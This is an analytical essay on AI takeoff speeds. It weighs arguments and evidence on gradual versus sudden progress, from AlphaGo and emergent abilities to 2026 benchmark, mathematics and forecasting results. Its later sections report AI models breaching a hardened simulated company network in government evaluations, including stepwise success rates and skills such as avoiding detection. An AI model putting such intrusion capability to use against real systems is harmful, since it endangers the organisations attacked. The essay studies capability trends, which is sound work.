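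The question is then how much computing power one idea can save. Christiano cites an OpenAI estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in ImageNet image recognition took a little over a year to halve. A hundredfold saving is between six and seven halvings, or perhaps eight years of progress at that rate. A saving that large from a single idea would be extraordinary, but it would still fall just short of AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

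Some people expect an idea that would put one system far ahead because they think intelligence is simple. Evolution seems to have found it fairly quickly, and the mental steps used in Go might be nearly enough for many other intellectual tasks. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet discontinuities are rare. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, may also already be the simple method. Developers would then mainly need more hardware, which usually grows steadily.

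Copying a trained system can make an existing jump more important, but it's hard to see how it could create one. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so developers can run many copies as soon as training ends. If training takes 10,000 chips and one copy runs on 10, the same chips can run 1,000 copies. AI Impacts compares this to releasing a new audio player. Anyone can copy the program onto millions of computers, but most of them already have a slightly worse one.

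AI Impacts once proposed an experiment that could show how much ideas and hardware each matter. A student who knew only what researchers understood about neural networks in the 1970s or 1980s would try to match current results on modern computers. If the student came close, the old ideas had mostly just needed better hardware. If the student failed badly, later ideas were essential, and it would be more plausible that another new idea could let today's hardware do much more.

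### Chimpanzees and people

Human evolution is the best-known example of a sudden gain in general ability. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution with the history of AI research since 1955. On that scale, seven million years is about one year, though he calls the comparison very forced. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have about four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

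Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change to a mind can give it many new abilities at once. The brains that evolved to make hand axes and outwit rivals could also design nuclear power stations.

Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for science or technology, so an ability that hardly affected survival could stay undeveloped even if a simple change would have greatly improved it. AI developers want useful systems and will look for such changes from the start. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years but forgets to hire anyone to sell them. Its sales jump suddenly when it finally opens a sales department, but few companies would make that mistake.

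AI Impacts adds that people may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to sharing what they learn. A small improvement in learning from others can matter a great deal. If each generation has a 90% chance of passing on a skill, the skill survives about ten generations on average. At 95% it survives about twenty, which gives people much more time to build on it.

Christiano's answer is good as long as developers search in the right places, but they may overlook a simple improvement for years while the potential gain from it could be growing. Still, evolution is a single case, and it selected for something very different from what developers aim for. Alexander concluded that the comparison with chimpanzees shouldn't carry much weight, and Christiano's argument seems to justify that.

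### What Yudkowsky saw in AlphaGo

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2008 about how suddenly AI would arrive. Hanson expected a gradual accumulation of inventions, as in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from human-like to vastly superhuman in a few hours to a few years.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted DeepMind's last Go program as evidence for his side of a debate with Hanson about "foom", slang for an extremely fast rise in an AI system's abilities. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies to matter more than a system's basic design. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, and it was both simpler and stronger than its predecessors. Go programs had also gone from never beating a professional to far surpassing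 all of them in two years, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't foreseen this and had lost money betting against such rapid gains.

Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his later, more general point that a system with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs won't necessarily have 95% of the finished system's ability. He thinks AlphaGo added very little to existing AI methods but still broke the trend in Go.

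In a rough check using DeepMind's tests, a version of AlphaGo with most of its ideas had much of its ability. When AlphaGo ran without its value network, its rating fell by 474 points, about half of its lead over Crazy Stone. Removing that one idea therefore weakened it by about two stones, or two years of progress at the earlier rate. That is a lot for one idea, but the incomplete program was still about two stones ahead of every older program in the test.

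Another question on Issawiki is how good DeepMind's second-best design was. If the company had tried a series of designs, each slightly better than the last, its staff would have seen gradual progress while everyone else saw a jump. If only the final design had worked, the staff would have seen a jump too. Records of earlier designs at other laboratories would show whether AI tends to improve smoothly before outsiders hear about it.

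People can also read too much into a win at one game. A commenter in the forum thread *[Link] AlphaGo* objected that Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo could have applied equally to programs that beat professionals at draughts or chess. The chess methods failed in Go, even though people at the time of those earlier wins thought that searching through huge numbers of possibilities was fundamental to intelligence, and Go players surely used the same kind of brain as chess players.

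### Steep learning curves

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the word "discontinuity" misdescribes his view. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, he argues that people build AI systems in different ways and that each system improves along its own curve. Some curves are very steep at the start. Google's search engine, for example, improved quickly as it went from not working to working a little. A new AI system might similarly pass all human knowledge in an afternoon, soon after its builders got it running.

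Soares applies this to AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself several board games. He says nobody claims there was a jump in its learning curve. DeepMind had taken apart the version that beat Lee Sedol and rebuilt it, and the new design learned much faster. He thinks the main question is whether early AGI will come from existing systems that keep improving or from new systems that improve faster.

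Grace replied that she usually uses "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the previous one. She doesn't see why it would matter that a system learns very quickly if it ends up only slightly better than its predecessor.

AlphaGo Zero learned extremely quickly, but its strongest version was rated only 327 points above AlphaGo Master, which had appeared about nine months earlier. DeepMind had gained more than 1,700 points in the 15 months before Master, so its rate of improvement had slowed.

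A steep curve could still be dangerous if developers test a system only after training, because the system might pass human level during training without anyone noticing. Grace's test is better for deciding whether past systems would have given a warning, while Soares's point matters for how often developers should check a new system.

AI Impacts has heard people say that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in another sense, because a single system could play several games, but it hasn't investigated the claim. If the claim were true, and researchers had already been trying hard to build such a system, AI Impacts would expect more jumps around AGI.

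### Hanson on narrow tasks

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that the issue had always been whether one small project could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, not how fast a program could master one game.

Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as another simple, general tool. Computer scientists already had many, such as methods for sorting lists and for predicting one quantity from others. Each one beats people at certain tasks in many fields, but none comes close to general intelligence. Programmers solve most practical problems by combining such tools in complicated ways, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. Hanson therefore didn't expect a team to overtake everyone else by finding one last tool, though he accepted that neither his view nor the opposing one was easy to disprove.

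Hanson is right that Go reveals little about breadth. An AlphaGo ten times as strong still could not have translated a sentence. But his expectation that broad ability would require a huge number of specialised parts has held up less well. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's article, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that many of its points also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models. They used a simple, standard design and a great deal of computing power, and they beat more specialised programs at a variety of tasks without extra training for each one.

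The success of general models supports Yudkowsky's view of how AI works more than his view of how suddenly it will arrive. A simple system can improve gradually at many tasks as its developers make it larger.

### Christiano on slightly worse versions

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody will normally build it first. He thinks a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world. He therefore expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

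World output now grows by nearly 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. In Christiano's intermediate stage it would grow by about 19% a year, so what he calls a slow takeoff would still be faster than anything in economic history. He also told Alexander that he gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third. niplav cites a 2023 model by Davidson that also forecasts fast but fairly continuous progress. In its median forecast, AI goes from automating 20% of work to all of it in about three years.

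Yudkowsky answers that a design can be nearly right and still fall far short in effect. He points out that no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes didn't fly 80% slower than their successful aeroplane either.

Christiano accepts that inventions can appear suddenly but thinks they rarely matter much at first. The Wrights' aeroplane had to improve a lot before it was important, and by then many people were working on aeroplanes. He compares AI to a large industry, in which companies have already looked for the easy improvements. Korzekwa's survey of first versions supports him, except in the case of the atomic bomb.

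Christiano explains AlphaGo the same way. Hardly anyone had invested in computer Go, so a well-funded team could make large gains quickly. In 2021, he estimated that DeepMind's final program was 3,200 rating points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took about five, so the program arrived about 11 years early. After allowing for hardware and for ratings that probably exaggerate differences at the top, he settled on about ten years. Yudkowsky was wary of measuring the jump in stones, because in hindsight one can choose whichever metric makes the past seem predictable. But Christiano's graph of steady gains in Go dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

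Later in 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. By one estimate, it needed a quarter as much practice as an earlier DeepMind program to do equally well. Yudkowsky thought such a large gain in research close to AGI counted against Christiano's view. Christiano replied that few researchers had worked on learning from so little practice, and that the previous two years had probably brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain wasn't shocking.

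Yudkowsky then suggested that AGI might also come from a line of research that few people were pursuing. Christiano agreed that his forecast depended on this not happening. He expected far more investment in anything close to transformative AI than language models were receiving in 2021.

### Evidence that could separate the views

The disputes turn on different facts, so an observation that settles one may leave another open.

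| Dispute | Would favour a sudden arrival | Would favour a gradual arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Christiano, on neglected ideas | A small project in a neglected field produces an AI system of enormous economic value | The most valuable systems keep coming from crowded, well-funded fields |
| Yudkowsky and Christiano, on near misses | Systems that lack one important idea have almost no practical effect | Each slightly weaker system is already valuable |
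| Soares and Grace, on new designs | New designs finish far above the best earlier systems | New designs learn quickly but finish only slightly ahead |
| Yudkowsky and Hanson, on complexity | One simple system performs well across most of the economy | Broad ability requires many specialised parts |

A simple system that became broadly capable (the last row) would be evidence against Hanson's reason for expecting gradual progress, but not against Christiano's, because his view also allows for such a system.

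Christiano's view is also easier to test than Yudkowsky's. In 2021 Christiano offered to bet on almost any AI development Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky found it hard to name one because he thought most of the future was hard to predict until shortly before the end. A large surprise in a crowded and valuable field would count heavily against Christiano, while a few more years of smooth progress would count only slightly against Yudkowsky, who expects the decisive jump to come late.

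## Gradual and sudden progress in AI models since 2020

Few technologies have as detailed a record of progress as language models. One index includes dated scores for well over a hundred of them since 2023. The record shows both steady trends and sudden jumps, sometimes for the same models, partly because tests convert ability into scores in different ways.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model must get every step right, and its errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%). At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

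The table below shows a model whose error rate halves every year.

| Year | Errors per step | Success on a 50-step task | Task length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.001% | 3 steps |
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 2 | 5% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 3 | 2.5% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 4 | 1.25% | 53% | 55 steps |
| 5 | 0.6% | 73% | 111 steps |

The error rate and the task length both follow steady exponential trends, but success on the 50-step task stays near zero and then climbs steeply. AI Impacts' formula, applied to the success rate with a straight-line trend, gives a moderate discontinuity. Success rises by half a percentage point in the first year and by about seven in the second, so the year 2 result comes about 13 years ahead of the trend. An exponential trend through the first two points also fits poorly, because it predicts a success rate of 186% for year 2.

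A small change in how a model works can have the same effect. If a model that is 90% reliable on each step can notice a failed step and retry it once, its reliability per step rises to 99%, and its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.5% to 60%.

Errors in real tasks are rarely independent. A model that lacks one necessary skill will fail every time, however good it is at the other 49 steps. Still, the calculation gives a sense of scale for a real test, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. If the steps were independent, reliability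 per step would only need to rise from 96.3% to 98.4% to double the success rate from 30% to 60%. With only ten attempts per version, the difference could also be luck.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this effect in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, began the dispute. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. In arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no answers right, and performance rose sharply only at about 13 billion parameters. The same happened with Google's LaMDA models at about 68 billion.

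In 2023 *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argued in reply that the jumps came from the scoring. An arithmetic answer with one wrong digit counts as completely wrong, so a model can get steadily better at each digit while its score stays at zero. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers, its arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. In a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that had been labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, one for exact matches and one for multiple-choice questions. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing stricter scoring rules.

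Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual gains, but they doubted that it explained every case. Later work partly supports that doubt. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted ordinary text. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the researchers used a smooth scoring rule.

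Scoring rules therefore explain many of the early examples but probably not all of them. Developers can predict some results well in advance. For instance, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. Predicting when a model will acquire a particular ability is much harder.

Calling the jumps a mirage also understates how important they can be. A bookkeeper has little use for a sum with one wrong digit, so the strict score may be closer to what users need. The smooth score is better for predicting when the strict one will rise.

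The dispute was about how abilities change with model size rather than over time. An ability that emerges over a tenfold increase in training may appear gradually across several releases, or all at once if a company skips the sizes in between.

### The Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For a mathematics index on the same scale, Epoch AI gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

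*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The formula has the same form as the Elo formula, with a question in place of an opponent, so a steady rise in ability can look as sudden in test scores as in matches against a chess champion.

AI models' abilities have improved at a fairly steady rate, except that the rate increased in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 14 points a year after OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. An earlier Epoch AI estimate dated the change to April 2024 and put the rates at about 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

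The first reasoning models also brought a one-off jump. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, almost 7 points above the record that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set 84 days earlier. That was about 10 months ahead of the previous trend of 6 points a year, or between 3 and 13 months ahead allowing for uncertainty in its score. Progress afterwards was 8 points a year faster, which after one year had added more than o1-mini's initial lead.

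Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of the four measures it tested. The exception was WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration there.

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The previous record, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169. At a rate of 14 points a year, the five-point gap equals about four months of progress. The discontinuity is smaller than that, because some progress was expected in the time between the two models.

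Fable 5.2 looks more unusual against the whole trend. A straight line through the 13 record scores from September 2024 to June 2026 passes within about 2 points of each. If extended, the line would reach Fable 5.2's score of 174 in April 2027, so the model was about five months early. GPT-6 Astra was already slightly ahead of the line. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI changed its method for calculating the index on 4 November 2026, which may account for some of the gap.

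On this index, a model would have to score 140 points above the trend to count as a ten-year discontinuity. The entire gap between LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model from February 2023, and Fable 5.2 is 78 points.

Leads over rival models have also become shorter. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year after its release in 2023, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead then changed 17 times, and the typical leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. This makes a decisive lead look less likely, but only among released models, because companies also have stronger models that outsiders can't test.

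### A second acceleration

Unreleased models also affect whether the recent scores look like a jump. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the difference. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can see a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. When the internal models are included, the step looks more like part of a faster trend.

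This is the same problem as with AlphaGo, where DeepMind's staff might have seen gradual progress while everyone else saw a jump. It also fits a takeoff that is continuous but fast.

METR's measurements of task length show a similar pattern. The longest tasks that AI models could complete with 50% success grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, doubling about every four and a half months, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. By June 2026 the record had passed a full working day, according to fasterplease in *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* Epoch AI estimates that growth in task length sped up by about 40% in October 2024, close to the date of the break in Epoch AI's own index.

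Task length follows the same pattern as the last column of the table above. It doubles each time the error rate halves, so it can grow very quickly even if no single model is far off the trend.

Software progress may also have sped up. Researchers had estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level fell about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall for models released from 2023 to 2025. If that is right, a new idea that cut the computing power needed for training a hundredfold would equal only 13 to 20 months of ordinary progress, compared with perhaps eight years at the rate Christiano cited for image recognition.

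### Earlier than forecast

Other models besides Claude Opus 4.6 have beaten forecasts while staying near their trends. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, did worst along with the general public, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

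Todd attributes much of his error to the break in the trend in 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old rate and the new one.

On the Epoch index, a forecast made in August 2025 using a rate halfway between the slower trend of 6 points a year and the faster trend of 14 would have been about 4 points too low by June 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so growth of 10 points a year would have led to about 158 by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. About 3 of the 4 points came from choosing too slow a trend, and less than 1 point came from the model being ahead of the faster trend.

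FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 or soon after, Todd predicted that the best model would score 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast. Short-range forecasts in a survey that Epoch AI reviewed were closer, with a median prediction of 40% for the end of 2025 and a result of 40.7%. However, the same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test.

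Whether the 94% score was also ahead of the trend depends on where the trend starts. Bengio and colleagues put the best score at about 10% at the beginning of 2025. From there, the odds of a correct answer rose about sixfold in 2025, from 1:9 to roughly 2:3, and another 23-fold in the next nine months. At the 2025 rate, the score would have been about 73% by September 2026, so the actual result came about a year early. But OpenAI's o3 had reportedly scored 24% in December 2024. If the trend starts there, progress in 2025 was much slower, and the 2026 result came more than three years early.

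Forecasters did worst on original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem.

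Todd attributes his miss partly to treating a rise in test scores from 2% to 4% as a small gain, when it is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

### Open problems in mathematics

The mathematics results of 2026 are the clearest recent jump. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a whole year was four, and mathematicians had resolved fewer than 32 in total from 1992 to 2025.

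The total for 1992 to 2025 implies a past rate of less than one problem a year. At that rate, the 32 problems in six months came more than 33 years early, a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. Even at the record year's rate, they came seven and a half years early. The break from the past is also clear enough that a researcher would surely call it robust.

Easy cases don't explain the count either. A single counterexample can disprove a conjecture, and a computer might find one by searching. But among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade.

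A large share of the solutions arrived together. On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to 372 maths problems, which an unreleased model had found within weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the solved problems included 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one list. Each solution took about three hours of computing on average, and most came from a single standard prompt.

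OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it solved around 9% of them. This suggests two reasons for the burst. First, an open problem counts as solved only when someone has a complete proof, so the number of solutions can stay near zero while models get steadily better at parts of a proof. Second, once a model can finish some proofs, its owner can try it on thousands of problems at once, while human mathematicians can't expand their efforts so quickly. The date of the jump therefore depended partly on when OpenAI decided to run the experiment.

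Mathematicians who followed AI results had months of warning, though not years. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946, and a week later human researchers used the technique to disprove another conjecture. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, models were producing new results almost daily by that summer. Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers twice saw a model's first attempt solve a problem he had spent considerable time on.

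This burst of solutions seems to conflict with Christiano's view that jumps happen mainly where few people have been working, because mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for generations. But his claim is about economic value, and most of the solutions have no immediate commercial use. A new method for multiplying matrices, for example, has a much lower exponent than earlier ones (the number of steps grows more slowly with matrix size) but isn't yet faster in practice.

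A count of solutions is also an incomplete measure of mathematical progress. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that treating open problems as tests for AI could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. If mathematicians value a proof mainly for the ideas it gives them, the count overstates the gain since May, though nobody has measured by how much.

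### The network that one generation couldn't break

The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate route in. The model started with no login details and had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems.

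In December 2026 the institute reported the results below. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the typical times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | 161 |
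| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 | 169 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | about 174 |

Models went from total failure to total success on the pass rate in one generation, but the same two models are 8 points apart on the Epoch index. That is about seven months of progress at the usual rate, again ignoring the change in how Epoch AI calculates the index.

The pass rate also shows no improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, although the newer model took about a third of the time and cost 60% less. A pass rate can register progress only while the test is neither impossible nor easy for the models taking it, and none of these three models was in that range. A model with ability between Sol's and Astra's might have passed only some of its runs.

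Tests of single skills suggest how this could happen. The AI security company Irregular compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Average success rose from Sol's 94% to Astra's 100% on attacking simulated networks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on avoiding detection. If an intrusion took 30 independent steps, a model that succeeded at each step 94% of the time would complete the intrusion about 16% of the time. At 85% per step, it would do so less than 1% of the time. Alternatively, Sol may have failed on a few kinds of problem it could never solve, one of which Zero Energy required. Either way, a modest improvement in single skills could take a model from failing at a whole intrusion to completing it reliably.

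The result may not apply to well-defended companies. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and one standard Windows protection wasn't running. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. But better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could have made the models more effective.

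### How quickly the effects follow

AI models' sudden gains on tests have not yet produced sudden changes in the economy. Todd and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on output or employment by now.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of AI's effects is limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast models improve. They expect models to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society. But a company has to reorganise its work before it benefits from a better model, and regulators, professions and customers have to adjust too.

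Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, for instance, instant discovery would shorten the whole process by only a third. They don't regard such limits as fixed, and want researchers to study how to speed up trials safely.

They also see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Similarly, when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of employees.

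Task lengths may be growing more slowly in ordinary work as well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that in OpenAI's internal use of AI from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Office work is messier than tests, and a few months of data from one company can't establish a long-run rate, but these data are closer to a performance proxy than benchmark scores are.

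The argument about institutions is weaker when AI can affect an organisation that hasn't adopted it. A hospital that doesn't yet use AI can still lose its records to an attacker who does. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

AI research may be another exception, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training finishes, without waiting for customers or regulators. Narayanan has said that no lab achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, but in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) he allows that self-improving AI could cause a discontinuity that his framework doesn't cover.
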